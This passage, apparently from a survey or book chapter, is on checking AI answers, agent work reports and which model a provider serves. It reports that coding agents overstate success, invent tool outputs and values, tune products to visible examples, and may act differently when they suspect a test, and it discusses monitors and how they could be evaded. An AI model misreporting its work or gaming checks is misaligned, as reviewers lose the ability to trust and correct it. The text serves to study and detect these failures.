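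The amount of inconsistency depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. It almost disappeared when they put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, but rose sharply when they asked them separately and added a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so they could also score forecasts of a single day's return ten years ahead, where the average profit was 0.008.

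*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports that most models already treat mutually exclusive and nested events consistently. The disagreement may be partly about how large an inconsistency must be to count. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit reached 1% of the stake on only 6 of 100 combinations of stock and date, so the model would probably pass a test for gross errors.

### A hard question followed by an easier one

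Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, used contradictions to look for deception. Their puzzles list who can contact whom, and messages can pass along a chain. In one, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. The researchers ask the model whether Lucy can contact Alice. The correct answer is no, because nothing links Brandon to Anna. They then ask an easier question in the same conversation, such as whether Brandon can contact Anna. If the model says yes to the first question and no to the second, they count this as deceptive behaviour, on the theory that the easier answer shows what the model really believed.

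The researchers tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 names, with a follow-up about half as long. At ten names, the score for such contradictions was 0.27 for GPT-4.1, 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini, and zero for o3-mini and o4-mini. The zero for o3-mini is partly an artefact of the scoring, which multiplies the rates for two wordings of the question and takes the square root. That model contradicted itself 10.4% of the time on one wording but never on the other. In most models, contradictions became more common as the chains grew.

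A separate score compares a model's accuracy on complete and broken chains of the same length. A model that leans towards answering yes is supposedly inventing links, and one that leans towards no is supposedly hiding them. Each model tended to lean the same way at every length, and models that leaned more strongly also contradicted themselves more. Wu and colleagues consider the combination strong evidence of deception.

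Difficulty explains the results at least as well, because a missing link is easier to overlook among 80 names than among 40. Wu and colleagues concede that the contradictions alone could come from a lack of ability, and that the lean alone could come from a systematic error. Combining the two doesn't solve the problem, because a model that assumes a chain is complete unless it notices a gap will make more mistakes on longer chains, all in the same direction. Both scores will then rise without any intention to deceive.

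The model also answers the easier question later, after another chance to look. In one example, Qwen3-235B wrote 3,130 characters of reasoning on the long question and included a link that did not exist. It then wrote 19,033 characters on the easier question and got it right. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model took a shortcut on the hard problem, which led to deception. But it may have noticed that the link was missing only when it searched more carefully. They also report that they found no stated intention to deceive in the reasoning they examined.

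In another experiment, they told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the models a reason to say yes. The models leaned further towards yes, but the rate of contradictions barely changed. This also suggests that contradictions don't measure a willingness to mislead, since they should have become more common if they did. The results also don't meet Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of a lie, because the models got the long question wrong even under ordinary instructions.

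### Asking the same question many times

The simplest consistency check repeats one question, such as when a minor poet was born, to catch a model that is guessing. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues introduced, turns the variation in its answers into a number. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The verifier collects several answers to the same question.
2. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "1912" and "He was born in 1912" count as one.
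3. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

If all ten answers are 1912, the entropy is 0. If four are 1912, three are 1915 and three are 1921, the entropy is about 1.09, and the verifier should suspect that the model is guessing.

This works well on errors that vary and fails on errors that do not. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two by sampling 15 extra answers to each question. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

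| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious than an error repeated every time. Larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their errors.

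A second model helps because it usually makes different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. A verifier who can't read activations could still ask another company's model the same question and look for disagreement.

Long answers cause a further problem, because once a false claim is in the text, the model continues from it with more confidence. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of false claims in the output of four small open models. Semantic entropy was roughly 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another than on the first in a run, although the later claims were nearly four times as common. No single detector is a safe choice for every use. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from trivia to programming,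 and found that their effectiveness depended on the task and the model.

### Consistent and wrong

If the invoice AI says that line 88 paid invoice 412, and later that invoice 412 was paid by line 88, both answers may still be false. A dishonest model can stay consistent by choosing one false fact and answering every question as if it were true. As in the sumcheck protocol before its last step, comparing the answers with one another can't expose the lie, so the verifier has to check something against an outside source.

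Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether detectors respond to truth or to consistency. They gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions and varied details such as the order of the options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of four detectors with three question sets, average detector scores differed clearly between answers that stayed the same and answers that changed. They differed clearly between right and wrong answers in only 6. The researchers acknowledge that the averages may hide some ability to detect errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, most wrong answers stayed the same, so repeating the questions would miss them.

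Rewarding consistency can make this worse. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules they applied, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. They warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to satisfy the checks without learning about the world. One remedy they suggest is an opponent that keeps looking for new checks the model will fail.

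Andrews and Sarkar are more hopeful about such training. GPT-OSS-120B gave consistent forecasts when it saw all 14 questions together, so it may be able to learn to consider related events before it answers a single question. They suggest using the trader's profit as the training signal, though they have not tried it. On its own, this signal would give a perfect score to a model that is certain every stock will rise by 150%, their own example of a consistent but useless forecaster. Developers would therefore also have to reward accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

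### Honest answers that disagree

Checks can also raise false alarms. If a user asks for the name of a mountain higher than 8,000 metres, a model can give a different correct answer every time, so semantic entropy will be high. The invoice check also fails if line 88 paid both 412 and 530, because both answers are then right. To avoid false alarms, Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand, but they acknowledge that some pairs may still have differed slightly in meaning.

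Correct answers can be unstable too. In tests by Ganesh and colleagues, shuffling the options on a medical exam left the accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat near 35% but changed its answers to about 60% of the questions, including some it had answered correctly. Ganesh and colleagues argue that users should treat a correct but unstable answer with as much caution as a wrong one, since a different order of options might have produced an error. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, but a verifier who rejects every unstable answer will also reject true claims.

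Giving the model documents made it more accurate but also made its answers vary more, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. A verifier can remove this added variation by supplying the same documents each time. Paleka and colleagues allow a margin for forecasts, so that 48% on one run and 50% on the next do not count as a failure. Averaging repeated answers helps only if the variation is random. In Andrews and Sarkar's test of GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical on all five runs, so averaging removed little of the inconsistency.

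## Checking what AI agents say they have done

When an AI agent reports that it repaired a program and that all the tests passed, a reviewer can check the report against the traces the work left on the computer, without relying on the agent's other answers. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a log of every command and its output. The reviewer can also look at the files to see what the agent changed, and run the program to see whether it works. These checks can expose a false report even when it is internally consistent.

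### How often reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the logs of the work they described. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning the logs contradicted it or did not fully support it, and 100 of these had two or more. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

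To see what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had disputed. Some belong to more than one type:

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It counted 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
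| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silence without having ruled out the others |
| Evidence about the wrong thing | 8.3% | It called a new version healthy because the old one had passed a check |

Many of these reports described real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes had not reached the place where the user needed them. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and computing time. A few long cases raised these averages; the medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

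The disputed claims can't be used to estimate how often challenges fail, because Yang and colleagues included a claim only if the agent admitted or corrected the error after a user challenged it. The set omits cases where an agent defended a false claim until the user gave up.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, then checked the final reports against the logs, the files and the feedback that the coding agents had received. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

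An admission of failure therefore seems more trustworthy than a claim of success, although with only 21 admissions the true error rate could be as high as 13%. A report that claims less is also less likely to conflict with the records. Wang and colleagues did not count a report as false merely because the product later failed hidden tests, so the other 31 claims of completion may not have described good work. Products the agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on those tests.

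Other studies give higher figures because they count only failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that explicitly signal when they finish a task. On a set of everyday app tasks, these agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models write code to control robots, GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 13 of 38.

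A reviewer who receives a claim of success needs a different number, the share of such claims that are false. The same results imply that this share is about 5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra has the lower share partly because it failed less often and so had fewer chances to make a false claim.

### Why agents report work that failed

Some agents report the results of actions they never took. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of the runs it classed as semantically wrong, depending on the model. The software running the agents was partly the cause. Commercial models used no tool in 469 of these runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a command and a final answer in the same message. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the command, so the answer gave the result the model had predicted.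 Qwen2.5-14B used its tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface.

Agents also build false reports on incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When a tool refused access to a file, the agents usually admitted that they could not finish, and only 15.3% of those runs ended in a false answer. When a tool returned part of the data without an error message, 38.3% did. One agent that received half of the rows reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

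*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a similar contrast. With a prompt like those used in real products, models never invented a value after a tool reported a timeout or a server error. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, they invented one 45.3% of the time.

Telling an agent to be honest doesn't help if it hasn't noticed that rows are missing. Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. This cut false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but on partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

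### Training models to confess

A model that knows it has failed could say so if its training rewarded the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe how OpenAI trains models to do this:

1. The model completes a task, and a judge scores the answer.
2. The model writes a confession. It lists what a good answer had to achieve, states whether its own answer did so, and notes any doubts.
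3. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone. The model keeps its reward for the answer even if it confesses to cheating.

The idea is that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking is then the better way to earn the first reward. In the confession, a lie may again fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily point to its own trick, and the judge can easily check it. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average than lying.

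The researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions, which the same judge scored, rose to nearly 100%.

Barak and colleagues also found that models are more likely to miss a failure in a confession when they were confused than when they broke the rules on purpose, so the agent that added up half of the rows would probably confess to nothing. Asking for a confession is also a weak challenge because the request is the same every time and a model can prepare for it. A reviewer can use an admission to decide where to look, but still has to check the work if the model admits nothing.

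### Five demands on a database fix

Yang and colleagues describe a case that shows how much a reviewer can learn from different demands. A developer saw errors about missing tables in a database. The agent added code to create the tables when the server starts, and reported that this ensured the tables would exist before anything tried to read them. But the code discarded every instruction for creating a table, because each one was in a block of text that began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and saw the same errors.

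The weakest challenge is to ask the agent again, with a question such as "Are you sure the tables will exist?" The agent can predict this question and answer it without checking anything. It had added the code, so it might well say yes. In the actual case, it found the fault only after the developer told it that the errors had come back.

Asking a second model can work better, even without new evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled robots and often claimed success after failing. Claude Code made 69.7% of its completion claims without looking again, and Codex made 92.1% of its claims that way. A fresh model, shown only the final images the agents had received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

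The developer can instead ask which command showed that the tables exist, and what it printed. An agent that only edited the code then has to admit that it ran no such command, run one and find no tables, or make up the output. Even real output may not support the claim. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it had to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. The developer should therefore ask for a check of the exact outcome. For the tables, that means listing those in the database that the server uses.

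Comparing an agent's reply with a log it can't edit exposes invented commands and output. It can also show whether the agent tested the version it delivered. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports in both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The log should record outcomes as well as the agent's messages. One of the agents built for that study reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but a separate record showed that it never had.

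In the database case, a log without a list of tables would show that the agent had no evidence for its claim, but not that the claim was false. A log can also support a false answer, such as the $32,000 total, which follows from the rows that the agent received. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the figures in an answer appear in the tools' output or follow from it, while a second model checks the agent for other mistakes. The monitor cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data.

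To settle whether the code works, the developer copies it to a fresh machine with an empty database, starts the server and finds no tables. The database must be empty because the agent may have created the tables by hand in its own copy while testing. With that copy, the server would start without errors even though the new code does nothing.

The developer also has to check that the result of an agent's action is correct, not just that it exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the example of an agent that enters an invoice in a database. The entry must exist and have the right invoice number and amount, because a check for existence alone would accept a half-finished entry. Somebody has to write these conditions for each task, since software can't work them out from the agent's command.

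Suppose the agent repairs its work by creating only the tables named in the error messages. The rerun succeeds, but the server will fail again as soon as it needs another table. The developer can expose this with a hidden test after the agent delivers its code, either by adding a new table to the database design and restarting the server, or by starting from last year's version of the database. The code must stay fixed after delivery so that the agent can't adapt it to the test.

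Wang and colleagues measured how much difference hidden tests make. When coding agents had to build an AI agent from scratch, the researchers showed them two example cases and hid six others. In eleven runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but these agents averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One finished agent recognised the two examples by phrases in them and ran queries written for each, and it failed all six hidden cases.

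The hidden cases covered only what was in the written request. A developer who tests for something outside the request learns little about whether the agent's report was true. Hidden tests are also a sample, so a fix that fails only under rare conditions may pass them.

### Reading the log without asking anything

Yang and colleagues also tested passive detection. Their detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common false claims. It splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the log of the work that came before. For comparison, they gave the same model the report and the log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

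| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

About 3.3% of the claims that FaithDetector cleared were unfaithful. This is a strong result for a method that doesn't question the agent, and it probably works better than asking the agent again. The method depends on the log, because a reader who has only the report can't see what the agent left out.

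However, two of the researchers had produced the answer key by labelling the claims from the same logs, and the test left out claims that the logs could not settle. They could not rerun the work, because the transcripts do not contain enough information to restore the original environments. The 93.06% therefore measures how well FaithDetector agrees with a careful human reader of the log, and does not directly compare it with a rerun. In the database case, a reader could find the fault if the log contained both the new code and the table definitions, but without the definitions only a test would reveal it.

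A model that reads an agent's log can also mistake effort for success. Advani found that AI judges treated longer and more complex series of actions as evidence of success. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that asked a model whether the final answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then moved most of this check into ordinary code that looks up the numbers.

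Yang and colleagues warn that agents could learn to write reports that evade such a detector if developers use it as a reward in training.

### Costs and actions that cannot be repeated

The stronger demands require more work from the reviewer. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor makes 6.4 extra model calls per run on average, while the agent takes 11 steps. Most of these calls are for watching the agent as it works, and checking the final answer takes at most one. Restarting a server takes a minute or two, but rerunning a long job can take as long as the job itself. When the job is training an AI model, verifiers can rerun selected segments instead. Somebody also has to devise any hidden tests.

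A company can have software read every log, rerun a random sample of jobs, and reserve hidden tests for work that could do serious harm. Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what they accept, merge or deploy. The random sample is still necessary because the software can miss a false report and reviewers may not know which jobs are dangerous.

Some actions are unsafe to repeat. If an agent reports that it has paid a supplier, a reviewer who reruns the task to check could pay the supplier twice, and the software may not prevent this. Wang and colleagues examined 33 modified AI agents, and 14 allowed an operation they should have refused, such as repeating one that must run only once.

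When an agent says it has made a payment, a reviewer can rerun the job on a copy that uses a fake payment service, but this shows only that the program can make a payment. To find out whether it made this one, the reviewer has to look at the bank's records. They may also have to wait, because a payment that has not yet appeared in the records looks like a failure, and an agent that tries again too soon would pay twice. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no later check can bring it back, so somebody has to approve the deletion beforehand.

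### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that expects a check from the start may work more carefully than usual. One that notices the check only after delivering its work can't improve that work, but it may answer questions more honestly than usual. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended.

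This figure does not show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations. This awareness is a danger if an agent can tell tests from ordinary work, because it could then behave differently in the two settings. It would matter less if models suspected a test just as often in ordinary work.

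A company can reduce this risk by auditing real jobs, chosen at random after delivery, so that the agent gets the same instructions and tools whether or not an audit follows. If the agent works carefully because any job might be audited, the company still gets what it wanted. The reports that Yang and colleagues sampled also came from ordinary work, so the 37.24% does not depend on how agents behave when researchers test them.

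Random selection protects the original work, but the product may still recognise a hidden test when it runs. A database fix normally behaves the same for everyone, although an agent could write code that looks for signs of a test machine. A product that is itself an AI agent, as in *AgentSWE*, reads each test case and may notice that the case is artificial. The reviewer should therefore take hidden cases from real use where possible and run them on a machine set up like customers' machines.

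## Checking which model is running and what it computed

When a customer pays a provider to use a particular AI model, the text they get back doesn't show which model wrote it. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or an older release, or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights (the numbers set during training) with less precision. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, which found that the answers from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the original weights.

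To check which model is running, the customer needs a question that different models answer differently and whose answers the provider can't easily imitate. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the provider can instruct it to give any name.

### Asking for a random number

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own habits. When Bruckner asked four models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o moved between 42, 37 and 57. A test of a provider's claim can use these habits:

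1. The customer chooses several one-word requests, such as for a random number, colour, animal or city. The full set has ten requests in each of four languages.
2. The customer puts each request about 15 times to a copy of the model that they trust, such as the developer's own service, and records how often each answer comes up.
3. The customer does the same with the provider under test.
4. For each request, the customer calculates how far apart the two sets of frequencies are. If the average distance is below a threshold, the customer accepts the claim.

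The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is 0.31.

Fifteen answers never reproduce a model's frequencies exactly, so a strict threshold rejects honest providers and a loose one accepts impostors. To measure these errors, Bruckner collected answers from 165 models and split each model's answers into two halves. The median distance was 0.14 between halves from the same model and 0.46 between different models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of same-model pairs and accepted 7.3% of different-model pairs. With only eight requests, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate was 10.6%. Collecting all 326,047 answers in the study cost $34.

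That makes the test a cheap way to decide which providers deserve a closer look, but it is too weak to support an accusation. If 5% of providers cheated, about six in ten of those that failed the test would be honest. Real audits are also harder than the experiment, in which both halves came from the same mix of providers. When the trusted answers came from a different provider, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer. If the developer itself has switched models, its service is no longer a trustworthy reference.

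### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that wants to run the advertised model only for testers has to recognise the test. This is easy with some older tests, which rely on strange, specially optimised strings. An everyday question such as "pick a city" looks like ordinary traffic, and an auditor can reword or translate it without limit. To pass every such question, a provider would need a cheaper model that reproduces the advertised model's usual answers, even to questions nobody has written yet. Bruckner argues that running such a model would come close to running the advertised one.

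The argument is plausible, but Bruckner has not yet tested the method with reworded questions. Rewording a question may change which numbers a model picks most often, so the auditor has to put the new version to the trusted copy too.

A provider can also recognise a test question if it looks different from the requests the service normally receives. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies services that sell coding agents, where an ordinary request includes a description of the agent's tools and a one-word question does not. It simulated a provider that recognised half of one group of test questions and used the advertised model to answer those. The paper's method then caught a 4-bit version of the model in only 15% of audits, compared with every audit when the provider recognised none of the questions.

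Disguising the test as a coding job works only if the job is realistic. A simple text classifier, given ten leaked audits as examples, recognised at least 99.6% of further audits built from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real problems reported in open-source projects. Lu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to take tasks from the same projects that ordinary customers work on.

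### Honest settings that look like fraud

An honest provider may run the advertised model with settings the auditor didn't expect. It may turn off the model's reasoning, add its own instructions or change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. These changes can alter the answers more than switching models does. In tests by Lu and colleagues, three authorised settings moved the behaviour of Qwen3.5-27B further from its default than three altered copies of the model did. When the researchers widened the test's tolerance enough to accept every authorised setting, the test caught none of the altered copies.

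Collecting more evidence made false accusations more common. Across six tests of open models, comparison with the default settings alone led to false accusations in 23.7% of audits of honest providers with one batch of tasks and 37.0% with four. This is expected, because the provider's answers do differ from the reference, and a larger sample shows the difference more clearly.

CertClaim makes the permitted settings part of the claim. The auditor lists the permitted combinations of settings, usually six to nine, and records how the model behaves under each. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single combination fits all the evidence. Suppose a service uses its tools the way the advertised model does with reasoning off, but answers number questions the way that model does with reasoning on. Each result fits a permitted combination, but no single combination fits both, so the service fails.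 Lu and colleagues caught all the 4-bit copies that ran under a permitted combination when they required one combination to fit all the evidence, but 66.7% when they let each kind of evidence match a different one.

Lu and colleagues prove that an honest provider fails the audit at most 5% of the time if it keeps to one listed setting throughout. The guarantee does not cover honest settings missing from the list. In 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, the method had an average AUROC of 0.992, while none of six earlier methods exceeded 0.77. It did worst on blends of a model with its predecessor, some of which behaved almost exactly like the advertised version.

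### Replacing one answer in ten

A careful provider might replace only some of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for this in ordinary replies, which the auditor scores with a private copy of the advertised model. At each word, or part of a word, the copy gives a probability to the one that the provider returned. The surprise s is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely word has a high surprise. If H is the average surprise that the copy expects at that point and σ² is its variance, the score of a reply is

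z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

A reply from the advertised model should score near zero. The auditor then adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores of all 200 replies add up to about zero, and counts the replies that still score above 3. If the provider is running the advertised model with different settings, the scores tend to shift in the same direction, so the adjustment removes most of the shift. If the provider has substituted another model, some replies will score high at any temperature.

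For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor raises the alarm if more than seven of the 200 stand out. The limit comes from running the same procedure on the genuine model under 18 honest settings. The table shows how often the method caught a provider that replaced 10% of the answers:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short replies | Long replies, provider's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
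| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The last substitute was still almost undetectable in long replies, even when it wrote a quarter of them. This is a serious gap because a provider could easily keep an old release running.

On 26 services the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. This result again depends on listing the right settings. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9% on short replies. Another service openly added its own instructions to every prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The method also requires a copy of the weights, so customers can't use it on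 closed models.

### Opening one path through the computation

These tests compare a provider's general behaviour with a model's, so they can't show how the provider produced one particular answer. For that, the provider has to supply evidence about the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check only a small part of that computation.

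A neural network calculates in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes the values from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function φ:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Before any customer arrives, somebody trustworthy publishes the root of a hash tree over the model's weights. A check then goes as follows:

1. The server runs the model, records the value of every neuron, and sends its answer with the root of a second hash tree over the record.
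2. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer, then a random one among those that feed into it, and continues until it reaches the input.
3. For each neuron on this path, the server opens its value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them.
4. The client confirms that all of these match the two roots, recalculates each neuron on the path, and accepts if every result agrees. The values at the bottom must match the client's own prompt.

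A server that ran a different model would often pass a simpler check of a few neurons scattered over the whole network, because related models tend to do nearly the same thing in their early layers and diverge later. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model. If the server had run the base model, recalculating its values with the chat version's weights would have given an average discrepancy of 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks of layers and 0.267 in the last. Checking a neuron from an early layer would therefore give little evidence of which model ran. A path always includes the late layers, and it connects the answer to the prompt.

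The experiments suggest that the method can detect a server that runs another model and commits honestly to that model's values. Two image classifiers trained on different animals differed on all 176,100 random paths the researchers tried. The two Llama models also differed on every path, although their weights were only about 5% apart. But that test used just 25 short texts.

A server could also invent its record. The researchers tried several ways to do this, such as swapping the most and least likely next words and then adjusting the internal values to fit, and all of them left measurable discrepancies. But the client has to tolerate small differences because computers round their results, and a larger tolerance makes forgery easier. On a small three-layer network, one attack's success rate rose from 0% at a tolerance of 0.0001 to 73.3% at 0.1.

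The method gives little protection against a server that falsifies only a small part of the computation. If the server falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The client would need about 12,000 independent paths to have a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. They add that, like other spot checks, the method may still deter a provider that answers many queries or faces a heavy penalty.

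A passed check shows only that the advertised model probably produced the answer, which may still be false. The check also reveals some of the model's weights, so a company that keeps its model secret would not accept it.

### When two servers disagree

A client who can pay two servers has a stronger option if at least one of them is honest. If both give the same answer, the client accepts it. If not, a referee finds the first step where their calculations differ.

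The servers put all the values in the network in a fixed order, so that each depends only on earlier ones, and each server commits to its own list. Every entry contains a value and a hash of all the values before it. Suppose there are 16 values and the servers first disagree at the 11th:

1. The referee compares entry 8. The entries match, so the servers agree on everything up to that point.
2. Entry 12 differs, so the first disagreement lies between 9 and 12.
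3. Entry 10 matches.
4. Entry 11 differs, so the disagreement starts there.

The servers then open the values and weights that go into number 11. They already agree on those values, and the published root fixes the weights, so the referee recalculates one neuron and sees which server is wrong. With a billion values, the search takes 30 comparisons. Comparing two hashes shows the referee which half to search, whereas in the debate about counting primes, Bob had to know which half was false. Without the hashes, two lists could differ at entry 5 and happen to agree again at entry 8, and the referee would search the wrong half.

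Both servers must calculate identically down to the last digit, or a difference in rounding would look like a false answer. A client also can't use this method on a closed model that only one company runs.

### Proving every step

In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the server uses sumcheck and related methods to give a full cryptographic proof that every step of the computation was correct. This requires no second server and doesn't depend on luck in choosing which path to check. The proof is for one exact function, but ordinary AI software can round differently depending on the hardware or on which other requests it is handling, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

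For Qwen2.5-32B and a 4,096-token sequence, making the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The client can check the proof in 19 seconds on a single processor core without the weights. According to Solberg's analysis, a single attempt at a false proof has about a one in 10³¹ chance of succeeding.

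The whole-number version is a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a client could reconstruct all the weights from about 19,000 proofs. The system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

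Anthropic's FlashProve can hide the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a 400-billion-parameter model and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes, although by default each proof covers only one token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt.

Song combines cryptographic proof with sampling. The provider runs its normal software, commits to a record of the computation, and then proves that randomly chosen blocks are right to within the expected rounding error. By default, the proof is meant to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation, weighted by compute, is bad. A provider can retry in private until the sample misses every bad block, so Song is designed to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the work is bad, 105 random blocks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and the combined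 probability of success over 2⁶⁴ attempts is 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in all. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would take 2,073 samples in all and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

| | Anchuri and colleagues | Solberg | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client checks | One random path | Every step | A random sample of blocks |
| Model tested | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
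| Extra time for the server | About 6 milliseconds | 92.5 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Cheating it can miss | Changes to a few neurons | Practically none | Just under half of the computation |
| Are the weights secret? | No | No | Intended, but not yet fully proved |

The times come from different machines and workloads, so the comparison is rough, but Song's prototype took almost five times as long as Solberg's on a model about a fiftieth of the size, even in a mode that used only 153 samples. The advantage of Song's method is that the provider doesn't have to change the model it serves.

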